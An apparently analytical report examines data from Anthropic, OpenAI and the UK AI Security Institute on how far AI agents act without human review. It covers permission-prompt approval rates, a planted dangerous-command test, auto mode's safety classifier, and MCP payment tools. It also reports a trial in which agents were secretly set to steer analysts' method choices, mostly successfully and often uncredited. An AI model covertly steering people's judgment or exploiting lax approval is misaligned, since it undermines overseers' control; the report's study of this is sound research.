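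Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. In 32% the user supplied a correction or missing technical information. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they do this in about 3% of turns.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. They may have been watching and seen nothing wrong, or they may have been in another window. Jellyfish found that people were involved for 30% of the time or less in 83% of the longest turns, compared with 9% of ordinary ones, but its records also don't show whether someone was silently reading along. The difference is partly due to how Jellyfish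 defines a turn. It ends a turn when the user does something, so a turn can only become very long if the user mostly leaves the agent alone.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks more like people stepping back because the agent needs less correction than like people monitoring it more closely. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but it can only ask about problems it has noticed. The data are good evidence that manual approval declines with experience, but much weaker evidence that equally attentive oversight replaces it.

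Anthropic has better evidence for its argument that step-by-step approval was never worth much. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), its August announcement, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A high rate is expected because most prompts are for safe, routine commands. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans but approve commands without reading them.

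Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid professional testers in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they were probably less careful than developers at work, and Anthropic published the result to justify changing its product. Still, low stakes alone can't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were the same throughout.

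*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that an agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings indicate when human approval is a formality. It recommends that anyone who claims human approval as a safeguard should show how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they notice wrong proposals planted as a test. Anthropic's announcement includes a rejection rate and a planted test, and both suggest that people approve many actions in Claude Code with little scrutiny.

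### Who makes the decisions

A user who doesn't approve individual actions may still control the important choices. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, a model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

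A typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions per prompt. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged over 100 actions per prompt. It took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with eight when the user kept control of execution. At ten actions per turn, an interruption in 9% of turns works out to roughly one every 110 actions.

People who knew more about the task delegated more. Sessions that the model rated as expert had 12 actions per prompt, compared with five in novice sessions, and were about twice as likely to end in success backed by hard evidence such as passing tests. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert on a reconciliation script. This suggests that some delegation comes from people who know what to ask for and how to judge the result. It doesn't show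 that they checked each action, and Anthropic doesn't know what happened to the work after the session.

The 70% may also overstate how far users' own judgment determines the plan. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. For each of four decisions about method, the researchers secretly assigned the agent to favour one of two reasonable options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report on the trial, analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. Only 15% explicitly credited the AI with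 arguments they had taken from it.

A model that reads the transcript of such a session could easily attribute the decision to the analyst, because the analyst made the final choice. The trial shows that a person can direct an agent, feel in charge and still add little independent judgment. It doesn't show that experts accept bad advice, because both options were defensible and the researchers told the agents to drop their position if the evidence contradicted it.

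Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to grow with use. They cite what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. On this view, the experienced users who let Claude run may be losing the skill that Anthropic credits them with. Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older automation and from chatbots, so it is uncertain how quickly this happens with agents. The rising interruption rate is slight evidence against their view, since users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

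### Work beyond writing code

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying programs and running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic names management, sales and law as the fastest-growing groups among users outside software whose occupation could be inferred, but its post gives no growth rates for them.

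The move towards operating software matters for review because a command that restarts a server takes effect immediately, unlike an edit in a private copy. The permission prompt may be a person's only chance to stop the command.

Anthropic's figures leave out much of the least supervised use. Both Claude Code studies cover interactive sessions, in which a person is at the keyboard at least some of the time. The second study excludes "headless" use, in which a single command starts the agent, often from inside another program. Anthropic says the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity, and it has not yet developed a way to measure it.

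### Auto mode becomes the default

By June 2026, many people had reduced the number of approval prompts they saw. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is one of the few available measures of how fast people are loosening approval, rather than how fast agent use is growing, but it counts users with a rule, not the actions the rule allowed.

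On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless users or their administrators had already chosen a different setting. In auto mode a second AI system checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Auto mode was still optional for large companies in August, but Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

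Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people caught 13.6%, so the change may well make Claude Code safer. Most actions in auto mode sessions also now take effect without a person's approval. The announcement doesn't give the share of sessions that run in auto mode, so we don't know how much unapproved actions have increased. February's auto-approve rates date from when users had to choose to give up approval, so they are no longer a good guide to current practice.

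The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated checks screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is nearly 400 decisions a second, far more than the company's staff could read.

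## OpenAI's Codex data: growth by profession

Anthropic named management, sales and law as the fastest-growing occupations among Claude Code users outside software, but gave no growth rates. OpenAI has published such rates for Codex, its competing agent. Among OpenAI's enterprise customers, the number of weekly Codex users has grown 108-fold in legal work since February 2026, compared with fivefold in engineering. OpenAI did not publish the user counts behind these figures, and engineering has almost certainly gained many more users. The data also don't show whether people review the agent's work.

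### Three groups of users

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 as a command-line tool for programmers. People now also use it to draft documents, analyse data and write messages. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared three groups of users up to June 2026: individuals with personal plans, organisational users with business or enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers read the requests, so the researchers saw only aggregated results.

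The number of weekly users across all groups grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Growth was much faster among people who use Codex mainly for non-software tasks. The growth factors in the table come from *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the paper, and the other rows come from the paper itself. Output tokens are the small units of text that a model generates.

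| | Individual | Organisational | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens across both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Growth factor of non-developer users, August 2025 to June 2026 | 137 | 189 | 12 |

OpenAI's staff have the lowest growth factor and by far the heaviest use, because many of them were already using Codex in August 2025.

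The researchers used a 3% sample of users to estimate growth by type of user. The sample is large enough for June 2026 but perhaps too small for August 2025, the starting point. If organisations had 1,000 non-developer users then, for example, the sample would include only about 30 of them, and chance alone could easily change the growth factor by a fifth.

### How OpenAI identifies developers and lawyers

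The 189-fold and 108-fold growth figures are probably based on different definitions of a user's occupation. For the 189-fold figure, a classifier labels each request as the work of a developer, a general knowledge worker or a personal user, and each person gets the label that appears most often over 30 days. A lawyer who spends the month building a document-search tool therefore counts as a developer. "Non-developers" also include people who use Codex for hobbies or household finances. When the researchers checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees, over 90% of engineers were labeled as developers and over 90% of sales staff as knowledge workers.

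According to the growth chart's caption, the labels are based on what people did in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. Anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 and stopped using it before May may therefore be missing from the August count, which would inflate the growth factors. But someone who first used Codex for code and later for reports would count as a non-developer from the start, which would lower the non-developers' growth factor.

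To compare professions, Johnston and colleagues used a small model to sort job titles into classes such as legal, sales and engineering. They included only companies with good title data, and the median company in this group had titles for 84.2% of its workers. As validation, they list the five most common titles in each class, which lets readers spot oddities, but they give no error rate. The most common title in the research and science class is "quantitative researcher", a job usually found at trading firms, so some of the growth in finance may be counted as research.

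### Output by profession

The average engineer at an organisation produced 26.8% of their output tokens with Codex in June, five times the share at the start of the year. The figure was 15.2% for data and analytics staff and 1.9% for legal staff. But Codex produced 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined, and 17.6% of all legal staff's.

The two sets of figures differ because the first gives every person equal weight and the second gives every token equal weight. If two out of 100 lawyers use only Codex and the other 98 use only ChatGPT, the average lawyer's Codex share is 2%. But if each of those two generates about ten times as much text as a colleague, Codex accounts for roughly 17% of all the text. The legal figures therefore fit a profession in which very few people use agents but those few use them heavily.

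Token counts are a poor measure of how many actions an agent takes, though. An agent can write a long memo without changing anything outside the model, or delete a folder with one short command. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. About 40% of Codex turns are thus closer to conversation, and some ChatGPT turns are agentic.

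### Longer tasks and parallel agents

A model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. The share of sampled users who made at least one request estimated at over an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at over eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The sample was 0.1% of individual users, all of whom had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, so the figures are weak evidence about companies. OpenAI calls the estimates directional, and on 1,000 programming-contest problems they had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers.

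A larger problem is that the measure records each user's longest request of the month, so it can rise just because people make more requests. If one request in 100 were longer than eight hours, a person who made two requests a month would have a 2% chance of making one that long, and a person who made 30 would have a 26% chance. More frequent use could produce an increase as large as the reported one, even if the typical request stayed the same length. The monthly share of requests above each threshold would be a better measure, but the paper gives those shares only for May.

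Most users outside OpenAI still did not run several agents at once. In the week before 11 June, 67.4% of organisational users and 63.9% of individual users never had two agents working at the same time for more than 30 seconds. Among OpenAI's staff, the figure was 10.7%, and 28.6% had at least five agents running at once at some point.

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), a policy document published nine days before that week ended, gives a higher figure: roughly half of users ran tasks in parallel at some point during the day. A daily figure should be lower than a weekly one, since a week offers more chances for two tasks to overlap. The paper's figure of about one third is the better one to use because the paper defines a parallel task and the policy document doesn't.

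### The 108-fold growth in legal work

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reported that the number of weekly Codex users at its enterprise customers had grown since February by a factor of 108 in legal, 41 in sales, 41 in recruiting, 26 in marketing and 5 in engineering. If the period was about five months, the number of users doubled roughly every three weeks in legal and every nine weeks in engineering.

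Measuring growth from February favours the first four functions, because they probably had very few Codex users then. OpenAI launched the Codex desktop app that month, which made Codex much easier to use for people who had no reason to open a command line.

The example below shows the effect of a small base. Its starting counts are invented, and only the growth factors are OpenAI's.

| Function | Users in February (invented) | Growth factor | Users afterwards | Users added |
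|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 50 | 108 | 5,400 | 5,350 |
| Engineering | 10,000 | 5 | 50,000 | **40,000** |

Engineering adds over seven times as many users as legal, but legal's growth factor is more than 20 times as large. Legal's share of the two groups' combined users rises from 0.5% to 9.7%, so engineering leads only in the number of users added.

The number of legal users grew 108-fold from February, and the number of engineers fivefold. Legal therefore gained 107 users for each one it had in February, while engineering gained four. Legal added more users overall only if February had more than about one legal user for every 27 engineers.

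Figures in the appendix to the Codex paper make such a ratio very unlikely. Johnston and colleagues list the share of organisational Codex users in each kind of work in June. About 67% were developers of some kind, and 0.6% did legal or policy work. Combining those shares with OpenAI's growth factors gives a rough estimate of how many users each kind of work added per 10,000 organisational users in June.

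| Function | Share of users, June | Growth factor since February | Estimated users added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | about 67% | 5 | 5,360 |
| Marketing | 2% | 26 | 190 |
| Sales and customer success | 1% | 41 | 100 |
| Recruiting and HR | 0.6% | 41 | 60 |
| Legal and policy | 0.6% | 108 | 60 |

On this estimate, engineering added about 90 times as many users as legal and about 13 times as many as the other four functions combined. The sources don't match exactly, because the shares include smaller business plans and describe what people did, while the growth factors cover enterprise customers and presumably use job titles. Some lawyers will therefore be counted as developers. But even if three out of four lawyers on Codex were counted that way, the true legal share would be 2.4%, and legal would have added about 240 users, less than a twentieth of engineering's gain.

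A person's profession also isn't a reliable guide to what their agent does. In a sample of over 10 million enterprise messages, OpenAI found that coding and operating systems or agents made up nearly 75% of messages to agents. System and agent operations accounted for 32% of such messages in recruiting and 26% in sales. So a 41-fold rise in sales staff who use Codex doesn't mean a 41-fold rise in sales emails from agents, because some of those staff are probably building dashboards or connecting databases. Anthropic's Cowork figures avoid this problem because they sort sessions by the type of work, but they don't show growth.

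### What OpenAI would have to publish

OpenAI could show which function added the most users, without revealing how many customers it has, by publishing each function's current share of enterprise Codex users. The number of users a function added equals its current number multiplied by (1 − 1/growth factor). That multiplier is 0.99 for legal and 0.8 for engineering, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how many users each function has now.

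Checking the growth factors would also require the number of weekly users in each function in February and at the end of the period, the number whose job is unknown, and separate figures for companies that were customers throughout. New customers can greatly increase the growth factor when the base is small. If there were 50 legal users in February, one law firm that signed up with 500 people would multiply the count by eleven, even if existing customers changed nothing. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that new customers account for much of OpenAI's growth. Total output from ChatGPT Enterprise rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, but only about fourfold among companies that had joined by the start of that period.

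The same researchers drew a random sample of public companies to limit disclosure of commercially sensitive information. A similar concern may explain why OpenAI publishes growth factors by function but not user counts.

### Totals and later releases

Codex had 1.6 million users in March, according to *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (Kahn, 2026) in *Fortune*, and OpenAI reported more than 5 million weekly users at the start of June. About 20% of them were knowledge workers, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers. Personal users made up about another 5% and were growing more than four times as fast.

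These shares imply that Codex as a whole had about 3.75 million developers, 1 million knowledge workers and 250,000 personal users. If developers grew by 4% in a week, knowledge workers would grow by 12% and personal users by 16%, which would add 150,000 developers, 120,000 knowledge workers and 40,000 personal users. By June, Codex was therefore probably gaining about as many non-developers as developers. The spread of agents beyond software is large in absolute terms too, even if legal work is a tiny part of it.

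Later totals aren't comparable with the June one because in July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and began counting its users together with Codex's. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) put the combined figure at 10 million less than two weeks after the launch. By the end of September it had passed 35 million a week, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's developer conference. That is seven times the June count, but it includes ChatGPT Work, which was built for a much wider public than Codex.

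OpenAI's more recent releases also give growth factors without user counts. In October it announced that weekly agent users at small and medium-sized businesses in the European Union had increased more than eightfold since early May, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026). OpenAI broke the growth down by country, and Belgium's was the fastest at 12.1-fold.

A December study also covers professions, but it measures requests to OpenAI's most capable models and doesn't separate agents from chat. *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that these requests rose 3.5-fold per active business user between April and November, while all requests per user rose 1.4-fold. Engineering and IT staff still used these models more often than administration and sales staff.

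### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI sells Codex and has much to gain if people believe that lawyers and sales teams are rushing to adopt it. OpenAI's enterprise revenue rose 32% from June to July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), which announced the growth factors by function, urges business leaders to catch up with the heaviest users and offers customers a personalised benchmark. A growth factor of 108 is more useful for promoting Codex than a share of 0.6%.

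The Codex paper deserves more trust than the announcement because two of its co-authors, David Holtz of Columbia Business School and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, are from outside OpenAI. But both worked on it as paid contractors, and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was among the company's reviewers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, raises the same concern about the companion study by Chatterji and colleagues, which Holtz and Tambe also co-wrote as contractors. She asks whether the researchers found more than they published. She also points out the study's unflattering finding that companies' revenue per employee before they adopted ChatGPT had no significant relationship with how heavily their employees then used it.

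The published method protects against bias more than the co-authors' affiliations do. Johnston and colleagues give their sample sizes, definitions and the main parts of their classifier prompts, and their appendix includes the shares that put the 108-fold growth in proportion. Outsiders still can't rerun the analysis without the data. The growth factors by function have no comparable documentation, but their direction is credible because the paper's separate classification by type of request also shows faster growth among non-developers.

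The paper acknowledges that OpenAI's own staff are a poor guide to other workplaces. They know the models well, face no limits on use and attended training sessions during a company-wide push to adopt Codex. In January 2026 the legal and recruiting departments hardly used it. By early April it produced about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. A law firm that pays for its usage and owes its clients confidentiality may adopt Codex far more slowly.

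The ranking of professions inside OpenAI also depends on the measure. Legal employees switched to Codex late and quickly. But between November 2025 and June 2026, the median legal employee's output across Codex and ChatGPT combined rose 13-fold, compared with 56-fold for the median researcher.

### No measure of review

None of these figures measures how much of Codex's work takes effect without human review. If a lawyer asked Codex to draft a forty-page contract that would have taken a person two days, OpenAI would record a new legal user, a request equivalent to over eight hours of human work, and a large number of tokens. It would record the same data whether the lawyer read every line before sending the contract to the client or sent it unread.

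OpenAI's own descriptions suggest that people often check agents' work. The company lists partner review and client acceptance among the normal steps in legal and consulting work, and describes a sales agent that prepares a tailored response for an employee to review. But these describe intended use. Johnston and colleagues write that the heaviest users monitor and review many streams of work, but they measured only how much those users delegated. Anthropic did record approvals and interruptions in its Claude Code studies.

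The task labels also combine actions that differ in whether a person has a chance to check them. One label covers drafting, revising, sending and scheduling messages, so an agent that leaves an email in the drafts folder gets the same label as one that sends it.

Running times give the strongest hint about supervision. The top 1% of OpenAI's staff had agents working for about 71 hours in an average day, or more than four hours for every hour a person is awake. Nobody can follow that much work as it happens, so these employees must check the results afterwards or leave some unchecked. Such use was rare outside OpenAI in June, and the median user ran Codex only intermittently. The running times exclude non-interactive jobs, as do Anthropic's Claude Code studies.

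## The UK AI Security Institute's count of 177,000 agent tools

The UK AI Security Institute's study covers tools that developers publish for any company's agents, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures each cover one company's products. For the study, Stein counted 177,436 public tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that two thirds of them support software development and other IT work. Over those months, tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, slightly less than the roughly 36-fold growth in public tools of all kinds.

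### What a public tool reveals

An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to other software. It gives the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. If a shop's agent picks a refund tool and supplies an order number and an amount, the server passes the request to the payment company and returns the result.

Many servers run on the user's computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved agents in companies, notes that these servers have the same permissions as the user's account. Installing a file-editing server can therefore let an agent change any file the user can.

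Developers publish many of these servers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The publishers range from PayPal, Google and Griffin Bank to hobbyists. A tool sometimes appears there long before the same ability reaches the general public. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, while Anthropic added calendar tools to its chat product in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August 2025.

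### Counting and sorting the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, a kind of public bookmark, and added servers from a directory called Smithery. This produced 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, projects that weren't servers, and servers whose documentation didn't clearly define any tools left 19,388. Claude then read each server's description and listed its tools, about nine per server on average. Claude didn't run the servers, so the count includes any tool that a developer described but never got to work.

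The dates are approximate because the study assigns each tool its server's creation date. A payment tool added in August 2025 to a server created that January counts as a January tool. This makes the early totals too high and the growth factors too low. The study collected descriptions on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that day, and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. Servers that developers deleted before the collection date are missing, which has the opposite effect.

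Claude also labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. It matched each tool to an O*NET task by choosing one of 12 broad categories of work, then a narrower group within it, then a single task. The study mostly reports the 12 broad categories because the later choices are less reliable.

To check Claude's labels, 14 people with a master's or doctoral degree in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers. The table shows how often they agreed with Claude and gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures how much they agreed with one another beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

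| Label | Agreement with Claude | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action (tools) | 81% | 0.7 |
| Domain of work (tools) | 74% | 0.57 |
| Domain of work (servers) | 78% | 0.32 |
| General or narrow purpose (servers) | 72% | 0.3 |
| Type of payment ability (servers) | 83% | 0.42 |

People agreed fairly well on whether a tool acts, but much less on what kind of work a server supports. The 78% agreement on kind of work is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two thirds of servers are for software, so someone who answered "software" every time would often be right.

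Software would still dominate even if there were many such errors, but the counts for small categories might be far off. Claude assigned about 120,000 tools to software and IT and 1,642 to healthcare. If 2% of the software tools belonged in healthcare, the healthcare count would more than double.

### Downloads as a stand-in for use

Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on NPM and PyPI, the standard registries for installing JavaScript and Python software. Stein could match only 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total, to a download count.

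Downloads count installations rather than tool calls, and they count them unevenly. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine every morning adds a download each time, while an office worker who turns on a ready-made connector in Claude.ai adds none. According to the study, downloads may mostly show which tools developers are trying out rather than which ones companies use routinely. Downloads are also skewed towards software work. IT tools made up 90% of downloads from the two registries, compared with 80% of uses between January and August 2025 on Smithery, whose counts include servers that run remotely.

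Downloads are also very concentrated. On NPM, 13 servers account for 79% of them, and on PyPI, 13 servers account for 43%. A single mislabelled server could therefore noticeably change the results.

Neither registry shows which of a server's tools people use, so the study counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a search server with two tools and a browser server with 20 tools each had 100 downloads, the browser server would contribute 2,000 of the 2,200 counted uses. A few popular servers with many tools can therefore drive a trend in these figures.

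### The shift to action tools

The study's main result is the rise from 27% to 65%. Among "official" servers, which registered companies publish, the share of action tools rose even more, from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the change largely to tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. The 27% starting share is uncertain by a few points, since Stein's shorter summary of the study puts it at 24%.

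Downloads of tools that only read or analyse also grew quickly, even though their share of the total fell. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. If action tools still had about 27% of downloads in January 2025, their downloads rose from roughly 22,000 to 9.1 million, or about 420-fold. On the same assumption, downloads of all other tools rose from 58,000 to 4.9 million, or about 84-fold. This rough calculation suggests that the growth factor for action tools was about five times as large.

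Action tools include those for editing a file, running code, logging in and clicking on a web page, and their use is not always consequential. An agent might click through a newspaper's archive only to read it, or click "confirm order" and spend money. Browser tools account for much of the rise, so part of it is probably agents reading the web in a new way.

The trend toward general-purpose tools is better evidence of how much power people are giving agents. These tools, which work in open environments such as the web or a user's desktop, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads included some ability to act. An agent with a browser can do most of what a person can do online, far more than an agent with a tool for one company's calendar.

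About half of published tools are perception tools, which look things up, and only 36% are action tools. But the servers people install most often are ones that can act.

### Software, business and finance

The next table shows each domain's share of published tools and of server downloads over the whole period.

| Domain | Tools | Server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software development and other IT | 67% | 90% |
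| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Science and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% |
| Education and human resources | 1% | under 1% |
| Everything else | 5% | 1% |

Business, finance and customer service have a much larger share of tools than of downloads, so developers have built many tools there that relatively few people install. When the tools are sorted by occupation instead, sales accounts for about 10% of tools and 2% of downloads, and business and financial operations for 5% and 1%. Customer service has no separate figure. The study charts the cumulative number of tools in each domain but doesn't state growth rates, so readers can't rank the domains by growth from its published figures.

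Only 31 servers match legal occupations, even though OpenAI reported that the number of Codex users in legal work had grown 108-fold. The two findings are compatible because a lawyer's agent can draft a contract with an ordinary document editor, which doesn't identify the work as legal.

Stein estimated the stakes using an O*NET survey in which workers reported how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances. Most action tools relate to occupations with middling scores, such as systems administration. Finance is the exception, because accountants, financial managers and similar occupations score high and have more action tools than the overall pattern predicts.

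That pattern is very weak, however. The fitted curve explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so many occupations lie far from it and being an outlier means little. The sounder finding is that some high-stakes financial occupations have many action tools.

The scores also describe the occupation, not the tool. A tool that formats an accountant's spreadsheet counts as high-stakes, while one that can delete a company's live database counts as medium-stakes because systems administrators would use it. According to the study, tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

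### Did payments grow faster than everything else?

The study uses payments to test whether counting tools can give regulators an early warning. It found 47 payment servers in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Claude sorted servers into five levels of what the study calls payment autonomy.

| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to payments |
| 1 | Show information, such as invoices or past payments |
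| 2 | Create a payment request or link, without making the payment |
| 3 | Make a payment through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Make a payment directly, such as a transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet |

Stein shows the split between these levels in a chart but doesn't state the numbers in the text. He reports a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, the highest level. Human review matters most for these payments because a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

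It is unclear how many of the 1,578 servers can move money. The text describes them all as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include those at levels 1 and 2.

The levels also don't measure whether a person approves a payment. At level 2, somebody still has to open the link and pay. At levels 3 and 4, approval depends on how the agent is set up. One shop might connect a cryptocurrency wallet and have a clerk approve every transfer, while another lets its agent issue refunds without review through Stripe, whose server has a lower "autonomy" level.

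The number of payment servers grew from 47 to 1,578, a factor of 34. Over the same period, the number of public tools of all kinds rose from 4,888 to about 177,000, a factor of 36. These factors don't show whether payments grew more slowly than the whole, because the first counts servers and the second counts tools. A fair comparison needs the total number of servers in January 2025, which the paper's text doesn't give. That total depends on how many tools the average server had then. By February 2026 the average was about 9.2.

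| Assumed tools per server, January 2025 | Implied servers, January 2025 | Growth factor of all servers | Payment servers' share of all servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 698 | 28 | 6.7% → 8.1% |
| 8.5 | 575 | 34 | 8.2% → 8.1% |
| 9.2 | 534 | 36 | 8.8% → 8.1% |
| 11 | 444 | 44 | 10.6% → 8.1% |

Payment servers grew faster than servers in general only if the early ones averaged fewer than about 8.5 tools. Early servers may have been that simple, but their developers had until October 2025 to add tools before the study collected the descriptions. Because the starting count is only 47, small labelling errors would also change the growth factor, to 39 if the true count was 40 or to 29 if it was 54.

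Payment servers probably grew at about the same rate as the rest, and they remained around a twelfth of the total.

Some of this growth reflects how easy it has become to publish a server. The share of new servers with signs of help from an AI coding agent rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. When servers are easy to build, their number can rise much faster than the number of people who want one. Downloads would be a better guide to demand, but for payment servers the only information in the text is that downloads grew correspondingly.

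Payments by agents seem to have lagged behind the tools. In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that consumers and merchants had so far mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still made the purchases. Cryptocurrency trading may be an exception, since Anthropic's API data includes agents that execute trades, though these may be simulated.

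### What public tools leave out

A company that builds a tool for its own agents has little reason to publish it, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. Public tools probably underrepresent finance and customer service relative to software. Programmers habitually share code, and many of them use the same editors and browsers. A bank's payment system or a retailer's refund system is private, and so is the software that connects an agent to it.

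General-purpose tools cause a different problem, because they don't show which sector an agent is working in. The instructions for sorting payment servers list Desktop Commander, which lets an agent run commands and control a computer, as an example of level 0. But an agent that can control a computer can also fill in a checkout page. If it buys office supplies that way, the study still counts the tool as an IT tool, not a payment tool.

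This blind spot grows as general-purpose tools become more popular. The study suggests also tracking "skills", which are written workflows that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job and are easier to assign to a sector. It also warns that counting public tools will stop working if agents start building their own as needed.

Like any count of tools, this one can show where unreviewed action has become possible, but not how often people approve what agents do.

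### Later counts and the Bank of England

The count of 177,436 tools remains the most detailed, and *Detecting Shadow AI* still cited its figures in November 2026. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026), with data up to June, found 33,319 GitHub projects related to the protocol after filtering out those with little sign of activity or interest. Almost half of them dated from January 2026 or later, so the total roughly doubled in under six months. New projects peaked at 4,026 in March. The later decline is probably partly artificial, because recent projects had had less time to gather the stars, contributors or code changes needed to pass the filter.

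This study gives no sign that finance was growing faster than other sectors either. An automated grouping by topic put 568 projects under finance and 394 under cryptocurrency payments, together 3.4% of the projects analysed. The combined share of five established topics (finance, media, email, databases and biomedicine) fell from 14.8% of projects created before 2026 to 12.8% of those created afterwards. Chidambaram and colleagues don't give a growth rate for payments alone.

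The topic that grew most was compliance with the EU's AI Act, with three projects before 2026 and 307 afterwards. Its most typical words include "meok" and "labs", which look like a publisher's name, so a single publisher may account for most of this hundredfold rise. One publisher could inflate counts of tools or projects in the same way in any small category, including payments.

The Bank of England has been involved in the tool count from the start. Stein describes the monitoring as part of a continuing collaboration between the institute and the Bank, and thanks Bank staff for helping to make the monitoring useful for anticipating how agents will spread. It is less clear what the Bank has done with the results. *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, says that the Bank works with the institute on the risks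 of AI agents to financial stability, but doesn't mention the tool count. It also says that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

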